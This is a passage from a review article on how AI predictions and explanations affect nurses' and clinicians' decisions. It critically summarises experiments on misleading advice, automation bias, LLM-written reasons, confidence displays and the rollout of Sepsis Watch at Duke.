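| Accurate predictions | 7.9 | 3.1 | 4.8 | 60% better |
| Misleading predictions | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0 | 100% worse |
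| More misleading predictions | 5.2 | 5.8 | −0.6 | 120% worse |

In the experiment, participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. On this measure, someone who does 96% worse can hardly tell emergencies from non-emergencies, and someone who does more than 100% worse is more worried about the non-emergencies. The researchers report that misleading predictions led participants to mistake emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa.

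The algorithm performed poorly on some cases that participants judged easily without it, so unusually difficult patients do not explain the harm. Participants were in a good position to correct the algorithm, and hospitals often rely on such corrections when they say that a nurse will make the final decision. In the experiment, however, participants lost this advantage when they saw the misleading predictions.

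An average would have hidden this result. Suppose a model performed at its best for 90 of 100 patients and at its worst for the other ten. Using the midpoints of the two ranges, the average improvement would be 0.9 × 60% − 0.1 × 108%, or about 43%. A supplier could truthfully advertise that figure, although nurses would be unable to recognise an emergency among the ten. This example is simplified, since real predictions vary more gradually between good and bad, but it explains why Morey, Rayo and Woods want hospitals to report results separately for strong, mediocre and poor predictions.

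### Whether the annotations protected anyone

Adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference. Annotations without a percentage also helped when the AI was right and did harm when it was misleading, but these effects were weaker.

The second result may be surprising, since an annotation only points to a reading already on the chart, but marking one reading also draws attention away from the others. The researchers describe a hypothetical nurse on a surgical ward whose dashboard labels a patient low risk because the algorithm has missed a slow rise in heart rate over several hours. A chart annotated by the same algorithm would probably leave the heart rate unmarked, and a busy nurse might look only at the marked readings.

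This may also be why the annotations failed to expose wrong predictions. An explanation can warn a nurse only if it looks different when the prediction is wrong. If the model gives too little weight to the important reading, the explanation will probably leave that reading out too, and will still fit the prediction. A loose sensor is easier to catch because the faulty reading appears in the explanation and the nurse can recognise it.

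Further analysis suggested that participants could not reliably tell when a prediction was right. Morey, Rayo and Woods argue that the predictions had changed how participants thought about the patients, and that participants had not stopped trying or deliberately left the decision to the AI. If so, a hospital cannot solve the problem by reminding nurses to use their own judgement, because they will believe they already are.

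Students made up 97% of the experiment's participants, and 12 licensed nurses are too few to show whether qualified staff would do better. Experienced nurses have seen more patients and might resist a bad prediction more often, although the researchers say that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from the AI's mistakes. With only ten patients, the largest losses must come from a few of them, and a different ten could have produced a smaller or larger effect. Participants also worked from records, so they could not see that a patient was grey or ask him a question, either of which would have given them an independent reason to doubt the software.

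The experiment may have missed a small effect of the annotations, but the misleading predictions did so much harm that a reliable safeguard should have produced a visible improvement. The result applies to highlighted readings and is little evidence about written reasons or similar past patients, which the researchers did not test.

### How nurses treat advice without an explanation

A study of wound care shows how readily nurses accept wrong, unexplained advice from AI. In *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making*, Kücking, Busch and colleagues (2026) asked 223 physicians and nurses whether photographs of wounds showed maceration, which is skin damage caused by too much moisture. They first judged photographs without AI, then judged photographs with a recommendation from an image model. The analysis covered 1,338 decisions, six per person.

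Correct advice raised the odds of a correct decision tenfold. At that rate, someone who would otherwise be right half the time (odds of 1 to 1) would be right 91% of the time (10 to 1). Wrong advice reduced accuracy. Whether the advice was correct mattered more than the participant's experience, qualifications or skill without AI, although all three also made a difference.

*Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support*, by Kücking, Hübner and colleagues, gives details of the method and analyses answers from 133 nurses and 77 physicians in what appears to be the same experiment. Participants saw each photograph with a recommendation but no reasons for it. The recommendation was wrong for three of the six photographs. The researchers told participants that they would receive recommendations but not that some might be wrong.

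| Group | Average agreement with wrong recommendations |
|---|---|
| Nurses | 39.4% |
| Physicians | 37.5% |
| People with certified wound care training | 29.1% |
| People without it | 45.8% |

These figures count "not sure" as half an agreement and include mistakes that people would have made without advice. In *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence*, Kücking, Hübner and Busch (2025) gave 30 wound photographs to 481 health care professionals. The professionals were right 79.3% of the time on average, according to *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* (Tajima, 2026), a simulation study discussed below. Comparing an unaided error rate of about 21% with 39% suggests that wrong advice roughly doubled the number of mistakes, but this is only a rough estimate because the people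 and photographs were different.

The researchers conclude from the earlier analysis that nurses are more susceptible to wrong advice than physicians, but the evidence for this is weak. The difference in the table is two percentage points, and it grows to nine only after adjusting for training, diagnostic skill and other characteristics. In the 2026 analysis, which looked at accuracy with both right and wrong advice, profession made no significant difference. Wound care training had a clearer effect in the earlier analysis, where it lowered agreement with wrong advice by about 12 points after the same adjustment. People who choose such training may already be more careful, but it makes sense that someone who can recognize maceration is better able to reject a wrong answer.

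The two analyses' findings on trust also seem to conflict. In the earlier one, people who saw more benefit in the system accepted more wrong advice, while in the later one, trust in AI had no significant effect on accuracy. Both could be true, because three recommendations were right and three were wrong, so someone who accepted one more of each would end up with the same score. This balance also helps explain why introducing the AI had no clear overall effect on accuracy. A real product that was wrong half the time would be useless, so we can learn little from the study about the average benefit of a good one.

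Another difficulty is deciding which assessments are correct. Busch, Kücking and Hübner report in *Potentials and Pitfalls of AI in Wound Care* that clinicians agreed only moderately about maceration, with a kappa of 0.39, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Experts at two university hospitals assessed the experiment's photographs beforehand, but some participants who accepted a "wrong" recommendation may have made a reasonable judgement.

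Busch and colleagues advise making recommendations explainable as one safeguard. Their group's experiment cannot support this advice because no participant saw an explanation, and the earlier paper leaves the question to future research. The experiment did measure how much over-reliance an explanation would have to prevent.

### Changing the wording of an explanation

Obstetric nurses were the participants in an experiment that compared ways of wording an explanation. Cabitza (2027), in *How Explanation Framing Shapes Reliance on AI in Clinical Decision Support*, describes 52 participants and 15 clinical scenarios. The explanations used a gain framing, which stresses the benefits of following the advice, a cost framing, which stresses the risks of not following it, or a neutral framing. For the invented patient, these might be:

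- Gain: "Calling now could allow treatment before he gets worse."
- Cost: "If you do not call, a serious infection could go untreated."
- Neutral: "His respiratory rate and heart rate are above the usual range."

Nurses diagnosed more accurately with either the gain or the cost framing than with the neutral one. The cost framing also greatly increased appropriate reliance, but it often increased automation bias too. Both can increase together if the software is usually right. Cabitza's abstract doesn't give the size of these effects, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose the software is right in 12 of the 15 scenarios. With neutral explanations, a nurse follows eight of the right recommendations and one of the three wrong ones, so she makes ten correct decisions. With cost framing, she follows 11 right ones and two wrong ones, so she makes 12 correct decisions. She is more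 accurate even though she follows twice as many wrong recommendations.

Cabitza concludes that framing can improve performance if the AI is reliable. This is correct, but the wording gives the nurse no new information about the patient. It pushes her towards the advice whether the advice is right or wrong, so the benefit depends entirely on how often the software is right. For a ward alert at 18%, most patients would not deteriorate within the day, and a message about the danger of not calling could lead to many unnecessary calls.

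On wards where nurses already feel unsafe overriding the software, cost framing may sound like a warning that they will be blamed for ignoring an alert. They might follow the alert for that reason and not because they believe it, and a study that measured only reliance would not show why they followed it. The invented cost message also mentions an infection, which the deterioration model has not diagnosed. Developers who use such wording need to keep the general warning separate from the reasons for the estimate.

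### What questionnaires can and cannot show

More nurses have answered surveys about AI than have taken part in tests of its explanations. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention* (Jiang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 162 triage nurses at nine hospitals in Shanghai. All had used the same AI system for at least three months. The system took vital signs from the hospital's records, analysed the patient's main complaint and recommended one of four levels of urgency, but the nurse made the final decision.

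The survey asked nurses to rate, among other things, how understandable the system's reasons were (explainability) and how favourable they felt towards using it (attitude). Nurses who rated explainability higher tended to have a better attitude. The standardised coefficient was 0.385, so if two nurses gave the same other ratings in the model but differed by one standard deviation (a measure of how much scores vary) on explainability, the one with the higher rating would be expected to have an attitude score about 0.39 standard deviations higher.

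The survey did not test whether better explanations would improve nurses' attitudes, because every nurse used the same system. It compared nurses who found the system's reasons clear with colleagues who found them less clear. Differences between hospitals accounted for only about 2% of the variation in these ratings, so most of it was between individuals.

The correlation has several other possible explanations. A nurse who already likes the system may rate its explanations more generously. One who has worked with computers for years may understand the reasons more easily and also enjoy using the software. One who has seen the system make a serious mistake may give low ratings for everything. Because each nurse answered all the questions at the same time, a general tendency to choose high or low numbers could also link the two scores. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their results show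 associations, not causes, and that they could not fully rule out the effect of this rating tendency.

The survey also has no data on how often nurses overrode the system or whether their triage was accurate, so it cannot show whether a better attitude went with better decisions.

The survey is more useful for identifying what else might matter. Psychological safety, here meaning feeling able to question, override or report problems with the AI without fear of blame, had a coefficient of 0.401, about the same as explainability. The fit between the system and the nurse's work had a coefficient of 0.483. The same doubts about cause apply here, but these figures suggest that a hospital should study other factors alongside explanations.

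Some studies draw stronger conclusions from similar data. *The Impact of Medical Explainable Artificial Intelligence on Nurses' Innovation Behaviour* (Li, Zong and Cheng, 2024) reports that implementing explainable AI significantly enhanced nurses' innovation, meaning their willingness to find and try new ways of working. The researchers surveyed 368 Chinese nurses but did not implement any AI themselves. They measured "medical explainable AI" by asking nurses how far they agreed with four statements, such as that medical AI is easy to understand, so a nurse could agree strongly without having seen an explanation of a prediction.

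Li and colleagues surveyed nurses in two rounds, two months apart. The gap makes it less likely that a nurse's mood on one day explains the results, but lasting differences between confident and anxious nurses still could. To find out whether explanations change trust, researchers have to vary the explanations, which neither survey did.

### How accurate the software would need to be

If nurses can't reliably notice wrong advice, a hospital could try to buy software that seldom gives any. Tajima's simulation estimates how accurate it would have to be. It first predicts how often a nurse follows the software:

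reliance = 0.471 + 0.201A − 0.20E + 0.20C + 0.10AE + 0.10AC

A is the software's accuracy, from 0 to 1. E is the nurse's experience in years divided by ten, and C is the complexity of the task, from 0 for simple to 1 for complex. The error rate then follows from

error = reliance × (1 − A).

When a nurse with no experience does a complex task using software with an accuracy of 0.7, reliance is 0.88 and the error rate is 0.88 × 0.3, or 26%. At an accuracy of 0.9, reliance rises to 0.94, but the error rate falls to 9%. The table shows the minimum accuracy needed to keep the error rate below each of two limits.

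| Nurse and task | Errors below 10% | Errors below 20% |
|---|---|---|
| No experience, complex task | 0.894 | 0.779 |
| No experience, simple task | 0.845 | 0.670 |
| Ten years' experience, complex task | 0.879 | 0.740 |
| Ten years' experience, simple task | 0.806 | 0.539 |

The three decimal places give a false impression of precision. Tajima based the effect of accuracy on three experiments in which 3,502 members of the public, recruited online, used a model to predict whether people who had met at a speed-dating event would want to meet again. None took part as a nurse. Tajima chose the values for the effects of experience and complexity on theoretical grounds, not from these data. Tajima describes the thresholds as illustrations, not standards for nursing, and considers the order of the rows more informative than the numbers, but that order depends largely on the assumptions about experience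 and complexity.

The best-known threshold, 0.894, also adds little to common sense. If a nurse followed every recommendation, her error rate would equal the software's, and keeping it below 10% would require an accuracy of 0.90. The simulation assumes that an inexperienced nurse follows about 94% of recommendations on a complex task, so its threshold was almost bound to be close to 0.90.

The main version of the simulation also assumes that a nurse who rejects the advice is always right. Tajima tested a version in which she can be wrong:

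error = reliance × (1 − A) + (1 − reliance) × (1 − nurse's own accuracy).

If the inexperienced nurse is right only 60% of the time on her own, the required accuracy rises slightly, from 0.894 to 0.917. Unaided accuracy matters more for experienced nurses on simple tasks, because they reject more advice. If they are right 80% of the time on their own, they would still be wrong 8.6% of the time with perfect software, because they sometimes reject its correct answers.

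The last variation of Tajima's simulation is the most relevant to explanations, although the simulation doesn't include any. In it, nurses catch some of the wrong recommendations they would otherwise have followed. If inexperienced nurses caught half of them on complex tasks, the software would need an accuracy of only 0.516 to keep errors below 20%, compared with 0.779 if they caught none. An explanation that helped nurses recognise bad advice could therefore help as much as a large improvement in the model's accuracy. The annotations in the intensive care experiment did not help nurses do this.

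Tajima compares the thresholds with the accuracy of general-purpose language models on complex clinical tasks. Research published in 2024 put that accuracy at about 0.5 to 0.7, so the range does not describe the newest models. Tajima points out that a hospital can enter a new figure without changing the method.

Overall accuracy is the wrong figure to enter for a ward deterioration model, however, because few patients deteriorate. When only 4% do, software that never raised an alert would be 96% accurate and pass every threshold in the table. A hospital would need separate limits for missed deteriorations and unnecessary calls. It would also have to find out how its own nurses respond to each kind of mistake.

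### Testing similar patients on a ward

Neither these studies nor the comparisons in the previous section tested case-based explanations with ward nurses. Hou and Wang asked nurses about their preferences rather than their decisions, and the few nurse practitioners in the strep throat experiment treated patients remotely. A hospital that wants to show its nurses similar past patients should therefore treat the approach as untested on the ward.

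The hospital could adapt the design that Morey, Rayo and Woods used. Nurses would judge simulated patients with no software, with the software's risk estimate alone, with the estimate and the readings that contributed most to it, or with the estimate and the outcomes of 50 similar patients. The hospital would record whether they chose to recheck the patient, call a physician or do neither. The patients should include some whose risk the software badly underestimates, because false reassurance can stop a nurse from rechecking a patient.

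Showing nurses similar patients might protect them from wrong predictions better than annotations did. If the software wrongly gave the invented patient a risk of 3%, but nine of 50 similar patients had deteriorated, the nurse would see the conflict and might go back to his bedside. Annotations provide no second estimate to compare with the prediction. The comparison helps only if the display chooses the 50 patients without regard to the prediction. It also fails when both figures depend on the same incomplete record, because neither would take account of his colour or his slow answers.

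The conflict could also mislead her. If the software correctly estimated his risk at 18% but only one of the 50 similar patients had deteriorated, perhaps because nurses had called for help early with the others, she might dismiss a sound alert. The test therefore needs patients for whom the estimate is right and the similar cases are misleading, as well as the reverse.

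## When an explanation makes wrong advice convincing

In the intensive care experiment, highlighted readings did not protect nursing students from misleading predictions. Written reasons could do more harm because they give the nurse an argument for the prediction. One example explanation for the invented patient was "Fast breathing and a fast pulse two days after surgery can be early signs of infection." That statement is true even if he has no infection and his breathing and pulse are fast because he has just walked back from the bathroom in pain. A nurse who agrees with it may think she has checked the alert when she has only checked a general statement about surgical patients.

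Judging a colleague's advice by the reasons given for it works fairly well, because someone who is guessing tends to hesitate or hedge. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that people judge advice from software the same way, although a language model can write equally fluent reasons for right and wrong advice.

### How a language model produces its reasons

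A language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, writes by repeatedly predicting which words are likely to come next. If the text so far contains a diagnosis and a request to justify it, the model will likely list findings that support that diagnosis. Because the model learned its style from well-written text, its prose may not sound hesitant even when the diagnosis is wrong.

Often, as in Hou and Wang's survey, the language model that explains a prediction did not make it, so the reasons it gives may not be the ones that led to the prediction. In Xu, Hu and colleagues' *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), one model classified photographs of skin and a separate language model, GPT-4V, wrote the reasons for each result. When the first model mistook an irregular but benign mole for melanoma, GPT-4V pointed out that the mole's two halves did not match. Asymmetry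 is a real warning sign of melanoma, but benign moles can have it too. In the study, GPT-4V rarely invented signs but often cited ones that were unclear or only partly present, so a check for made-up facts would miss most of the problem.

A language model can also make the prediction itself and explain it step by step, which researchers call chain-of-thought. If the model writes the steps first, they can influence the answer, because it generates each word based on the words before it. But asking for steps doesn't guarantee this order. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues give an example in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* where GPT-4 names a cancer of the eye in its first sentence and lists the supporting findings afterwards, so those written steps cannot have led to the answer. Even when the steps come first, they may leave out what determined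 the answer.

### What a convincing reason does to a belief

Khanna and colleagues tested the effect of such reasons on 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital, who made 3,855 decisions. The researchers call the decisions diagnostic in their preprint, but each was about which of five drugs to prescribe. Students divided 100 percentage points among the drugs, saw advice from ChatGPT-4o, and divided the points again. They were paid more for putting more points on the right drug. The advice was right about 73% of the time, and the researchers randomly assigned students to see it with or without reasons.

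Their model of how a student updates her belief is

belief in the advised drug = p × 0.73 × w / [ p × 0.73 × w + (1 − p) × 0.27 / 4 ]

Here p is her first estimate for the advised drug, and the division by 4 spreads the software's errors evenly over the four wrong drugs. The weight w is 1 if the explanation does not affect her and rises as she finds it more convincing. Suppose she gives 40% to the right drug and 30% to a wrong one, which the software then recommends. If w is 1, her belief in the wrong drug rises to 82% and her belief in the right one falls to 10%. If w is 2, they are 90% and 6%. The wrong advice alone causes most of this shift, even in someone who weighs it perfectly, and the explanation adds to it.

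When the advice was right, students put 87.4% of their points on the right drug if the advice came without reasons and 93.7% if it came with them. When the advice was wrong, those shares were 14.3% and 9.4%. The effect depended heavily on the student's first answer.

| Student's first answer | Advice | Points on the right drug, without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 96.2% | 96.8% |
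| Wrong | Right | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Seeing reasons for the advice led students to give up right answers as well as wrong ones. Because the software was usually right, the average improved by 3.3 points. If both effects stayed the same size, explanations would raise the average whenever the software was right more than 44% of the time. Students also became more certain of their answers when they saw reasons for wrong advice.

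Khanna and colleagues used each change of belief to infer how accurate the student seemed to think the software was. When the advice was right and came with reasons, students updated as if the software were 88.2% accurate, 15.2 points above its true accuracy of 73%. Students who saw right advice without reasons updated as if it were 83.9% accurate, so the reasons added about four points. For wrong advice, reasons raised the figure from 75.8% to 79.2%. Some of the excess over 73% may be justified, because a student who recognises an easy question, or finds that the reasons fit what she knows, can reasonably be more than 73% sure.

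The preprint also contains arithmetic errors. In its worked example, a student goes from 30% to 85%. The stated implied accuracy is about 85%, but the preprint's own formula gives 77%. The preprint lists the value of explanations for everyone as $1.82 billion a year, but its assumptions give about $182 billion. These errors don't affect the experimental results, but the dollar figures are not a sound basis for a hospital's decision.

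### Whether clinical training protects people

Xu and colleagues compared people with different amounts of training. Their study appeared in Nature Medicine on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The figures here come from the preprint. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives the same main results for the published version.

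In the first experiment, 623 members of the public judged whether moles were melanoma or benign. Each person saw 12 photographs, with correct advice on ten and wrong advice on two. Everyone saw the model's prediction, and the researchers randomly assigned each person to see one of four things with it: the model's confidence, a heat map of the areas that influenced the prediction, similar images, or reasons written by the language model.

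| Display | Change in accuracy with right advice | Change with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written reasons | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Written reasons had the largest effect in both directions. Compared with the plain prediction, they added 4.8 points when the advice was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong, so they improved the average as long as the model was right more than about 58% of the time. Similar images also made wrong advice somewhat more harmful. As in the Irish diabetes survey, the software showed only examples that matched its prediction.

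The public was poor at judging the quality of the written reasons. Three dermatologists rated every explanation for correctness and usefulness. When the advice was right, the advantage of written reasons over similar images and heat maps was most noticeable among explanations the dermatologists had rated as poor. Xu and colleagues suggest that readers must interpret a heat map and compare similar images, whereas a paragraph gives them a finished argument.

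In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming the skin disease in a photograph. Without advice, their first choice was right 11.5% of the time, and advice raised this by 21.5 points. Wrong advice hardly changed their accuracy, whichever explanation came with it. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resisted the software's mistakes because they could check its explanations against their training.

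The data do not fully support this conclusion. Physicians who were right only about one time in nine had little accuracy to lose, so a measure of accuracy could not show whether wrong advice had persuaded them. The study's measure of deference has a similar flaw. It counts people as deferential if they were right only when the software was right. A physician who ignored the advice and was right 11.5% of the time would have a 78% chance of misdiagnosing both of two images shown with wrong advice, and could therefore count as deferential. The researchers also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students and found deference more common among them, but this may be because the students knew less about skin disease.

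Physicians' accuracy improved by 25.8 points with the prediction alone and by 17.7 points with written reasons, but the difference was not statistically significant. Zewe's news report, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, makes this result sound firmer than it is by stating that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. With written reasons, physicians' confidence did match their accuracy better than it did without AI.

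Specialists can gain from explanations on a task they know well. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists scored 79.9% with AI predictions alone and 82.7% when explanations were added. The score averages their accuracy on melanomas and on benign moles. With explanations, 34 dermatologists did better and 22 did not change, but 20 did worse. A related study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that explanations raised dermatologists' trust and confidence in their diagnoses.

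A ward nurse doesn't fit neatly into any of these groups. She knows far more about breathless patients than the public does about moles, but she could be in much the same position as a layperson when she reads about an unfamiliar drug or a rare complication. Her ability to resist a bad explanation probably depends more on whether she can check its claims, at the bedside or from experience, than on her years in the job.

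### Whether the format matters

Spitzer and colleagues had 101 American radiologists each diagnose 20 published cases from a short description and scans. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis in one of three formats: a short standard answer, a differential diagnosis (five possible conditions in order of likelihood, each with a justification), or a step-by-step explanation. Radiologists with the step-by-step explanation were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those with the standard answer.

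The researchers conclude that seeing the reasoning helped radiologists catch the software's errors. But their figures for how often radiologists followed the advice don't support this in the comparison with the standard answer.

| Diagnosis and explanation | Standard answer | Differential diagnosis | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right diagnosis, wrong explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
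| Wrong diagnosis, right explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | No cases |
| Both wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed step-by-step answers as often as standard ones. They were no less likely to follow a correct diagnosis when the steps contained errors, which suggests that they were not using the steps to check it. The format also affected GPT-4's accuracy, which was 80% with step-by-step explanations, 75% with standard answers, and 65% for the first choice in its differential diagnoses.

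The comparison is fairer on cases where the advice and explanation were equally right or wrong in every format. On these cases, radiologists scored 94.0% with the step-by-step format, 95.8% with the differential diagnosis and 89.6% with the standard answer. The step-by-step format had no significant advantage, although excluding the other cases left less room for any format to improve scores. Radiologists still did better with the step-by-step format in another analysis, which adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the format can influence radiologists, but it only weakly supports the claim that written reasoning helps them recognise mistakes.

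The differential diagnosis had the most worrying result, as radiologists often accepted the first condition listed when it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five conditions looks complete, so readers stop considering conditions that aren't on it. The justifications may also have contributed, because in the printed example they explain why the first condition fits and the other four fit less well.

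Earlier experiments paired flawed advice with simpler explanations. Jacobs and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, asked 220 clinicians to choose antidepressants. Wrong recommendations with a short, easily understood explanation made their choices less accurate than when they decided alone. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points from a baseline of 73%. Adding heat maps, which could reveal that the model was relying on irrelevant parts of an X-ray, recovered only 2.3 points, a difference that could be due to chance. The X-ray annotations that Gaube's group tested in 2023 helped non-radiologists, but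 all the advice in that experiment was correct.

Several of these results conflict less than they appear to. Explanations usually raise average accuracy when the software is right most of the time and people would otherwise ignore some of its good advice, as the Chinese students did. The same explanations can still make wrong advice more harmful. Whether a study finds this depends on whether it reports results for wrong advice separately and whether its participants know enough to have answered correctly on their own. The experiments with written reasons used GPT-4 or similar models, which are now several generations old. Newer models should make fewer mistakes, but the reasons they give for those mistakes may be harder to doubt.

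### Recording a judgement first

A common suggestion is to have clinicians make their own decision before they see the software's advice. Xu and colleagues tested this by showing half the participants the advice first and asking the others to decide first. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups, among either the public or physicians. The share of people counted as deferential was higher when the advice came first, by 19 points among physicians who saw written reasons, but this is the same flawed measure discussed earlier. Xu and colleagues call their results clear evidence for having people decide first, which seems too strong.

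The Chinese experiment is more discouraging. Every student recorded a first answer and was paid to make it accurate, yet those who began with the right drug gave it only 36% of their points after wrong advice without reasons, and 21% after wrong advice with reasons. Withholding advice until people have formed their own view may also make good advice less useful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved diagnosis when physicians saw them before forming their own ideas, but had little effect afterwards.

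On a ward, the software shouldn't delay an urgent alert to wait for the nurse's opinion. She could instead record how worried she is with each routine set of observations, so that her judgement is on record before an alert arrives. This might take a few seconds each time, though none of these studies measured the delay or tested the method with nurses. The record would also show when the advice had changed her mind. Xu and colleagues suggest getting a second opinion when that change is large. This takes a colleague's time but brings in someone who can examine the patient.

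### Showing how sure the model is

If the software is less confident when it is likely to be wrong, showing its confidence should make users more careful. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, studied this with 28 clinicians, about 60% of them radiologists. The clinicians classified breast ultrasound images on their own and then with four increasingly detailed displays, always in the same order. The model was 81% accurate. When its confidence was below 90%, clinicians trusted and agreed with it slightly less, and took about 50% longer to decide than when the display gave no confidence figure.

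The extra time would be useful if those were the cases the model got wrong, but the analysis didn't separate right advice from wrong. The abstract also claims that high confidence substantially raised trust and led to over-reliance, but the rise in trust is not statistically significant in the study's table. The table marks a 1.5-point fall in accuracy with high confidence as significant and an 8.7-point fall with low confidence as not significant, so the significance values may have been swapped. If so, clinicians did worse on images that were also difficult for the model, and the table gives no evidence of over-reliance.

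More detail did not clearly help either. Marking the suspected tumour raised clinicians' stress but did not significantly change how mentally demanding they found the task. *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 2024), an earlier report by the same group that also covered 28 clinicians, found that more explanation did not always improve trust or diagnosis.

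Khanna and colleagues gave some students a single recommendation and others the software's top two choices with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%. When the advice was wrong, adding reasons lowered scores by 6.6 points among students who saw probabilities and by 3.1 among those who saw a single recommendation. The researchers conclude that probabilities make the harm worse, but the difference between the two losses could be due to chance. Students who saw probabilities still put more points on the right drug when wrong advice came with reasons (11.6% compared with 7.3%), though they did a little worse when the advice was right (91.7% compared with 95.6%). Probabilities made students more cautious about all the advice, and reasons removed some of that caution.

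The software's stated confidence was also nearly useless for spotting errors. In the half of cases with the highest stated confidence, the software was right 74.4% of the time, compared with 73.4% overall. Before showing nurses this figure, a hospital should check that it is lower when the software is wrong. A confidence percentage beside the invented patient's 18% risk could also confuse his nurse. With a plain warning such as "No blood results since yesterday", she would know why the estimate might be unreliable and what she could do about it.

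### Asking for the case against the advice

Since a language model can generate arguments for almost any conclusion, developers could also have it generate arguments against the advice. None of these experiments tested a separate argument against the advice. The differential diagnosis format came closest, but it presented alternatives to reject them, and radiologists followed wrong first choices more often in this format than in any other.

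GPT-4's standard answers averaged 63 words and its differential diagnoses 209. At 240 words a minute, they take about 16 and 52 seconds to read, and 52 seconds is a long time for a nurse with several alerts to answer. A fluent argument could also persuade her to ignore a correct alert about a deteriorating patient, just as it could persuade her to act on a false one.

A short question that the nurse answers at the bedside avoids both problems. For the invented patient, the display could show the question "Is there another reason for his fast breathing, such as pain or recent exertion?" It should also ask about signs that the record might lack, such as poor colour or slow responses, because otherwise it would only help her find reasons to dismiss the alert. Her answers would add information the software lacked, whereas a written counterargument would only rearrange what the record already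 contained. This design also needs testing, since nurses may soon start ticking answers without thinking.

### Leaving the explanation out

A hospital that shows only the estimate saves reading time and removes the extra persuasion, but much of the harm from wrong predictions remains. In the skin study, the public lost 14.6 points to wrong advice when they saw only a prediction, about two-thirds of what they lost when they also saw written reasons. They also gained less from right advice without the reasons.

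Khanna and colleagues propose showing explanations only to students whose first answers were less accurate. They calculate that this would raise average accuracy by 4.7 points, compared with 3.3 if everyone saw explanations. They based this calculation on the same data they used to devise the rule, so the rule needs to be tested in a new experiment. Using it on a ward would also require the hospital to rank its nurses by skill, which is difficult because a nurse who is excellent with surgical patients may know little about dialysis.

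An easier option would be to hide only the written reasons until the nurse asks for them, and keep the estimate, the readings behind it and their trend on the screen. She could then check the readings against the patient without spending time on the reasons unless she wanted them. Researchers would have to test whether nurses who ask for the reasons use them to question the alert or to confirm what they have already decided.

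## Introducing the tool on the ward

Most of the experiments described so far recorded people's reactions to software that was new to them. A ward nurse uses the same tool shift after shift, sees some of its mistakes and hears about others from colleagues. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* reports interviews with 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist. Five of the 15 said that trust takes a long time to build and depends on continued use, and that explanations can help but can't replace that use. The warning system they discussed was still a prototype, so they were describing what they expected. Interviews at hospitals that already use such systems suggest that they were largely right.

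### Sepsis Watch at Duke

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina uses a neural network called Sepsis Watch in its emergency department. Every hour, it estimates each patient's risk of developing sepsis within four hours. The estimates come without explanations. Rapid-response nurses elsewhere in the hospital see each patient as a coloured card on a tablet, where red means high risk. When a card turns red, a nurse reads the patient's chart and phones the emergency physician. If the physician agrees that sepsis is likely, the nurse checks that staff order and complete the standard tests and treatments.

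Four months after the launch, Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020) began interviewing eight of the nurses and seven of the physicians for *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*. The nurses thought the model was accurate and better than the warning score they had used before. The physicians trusted it less, saying it missed some patients with sepsis and raised false alarms about others, such as people with chronic lung disease.

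One physician noticed that a call from Sepsis Watch followed every order for blood cultures by about an hour. Physicians order cultures when they already suspect an infection, so this physician learned nothing new from the calls. A list of the model's inputs would have revealed the pattern sooner, but it would not have made the calls more useful.

Neither group received explanations of individual predictions, so explanations cannot account for the difference in trust. The nurses had thorough in-person training, while the physicians heard about the programme in faculty meetings and by email. The nurses also received data on the programme's success, and several physicians asked for the same, including details of cases they had missed and the model had caught. But the two groups also had different jobs, since the nurses ran the programme and it interrupted the physicians. Interviews with 15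 people, four of whom had helped develop the system, cannot show which of these differences mattered most.

The nurses worked out for themselves how to make the calls persuasive. One said she opened with findings from the chart, such as a cough, a lactate test and antibiotics already given, and then asked whether the physician was thinking of sepsis. She did this to show that it was not a "cold call". Her reasons came from the chart rather than the model, but the physician could check them. In *Repairing Innovation* (2020), Elish and Watkins call this kind of effort repair work, because the nurses had to fit the technology into a hospital whose routines it had disrupted.

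Some nurses did not feel confident enough to call about a patient with little in the chart, so they waited for more results and lost some of the early warning. One nurse said it would be hard to press for antibiotics with physicians who did not know her. Early on, some physicians asked whether the programme had to do with lawsuits, and worried about being sued if they decided against treatment and the patient then developed sepsis.

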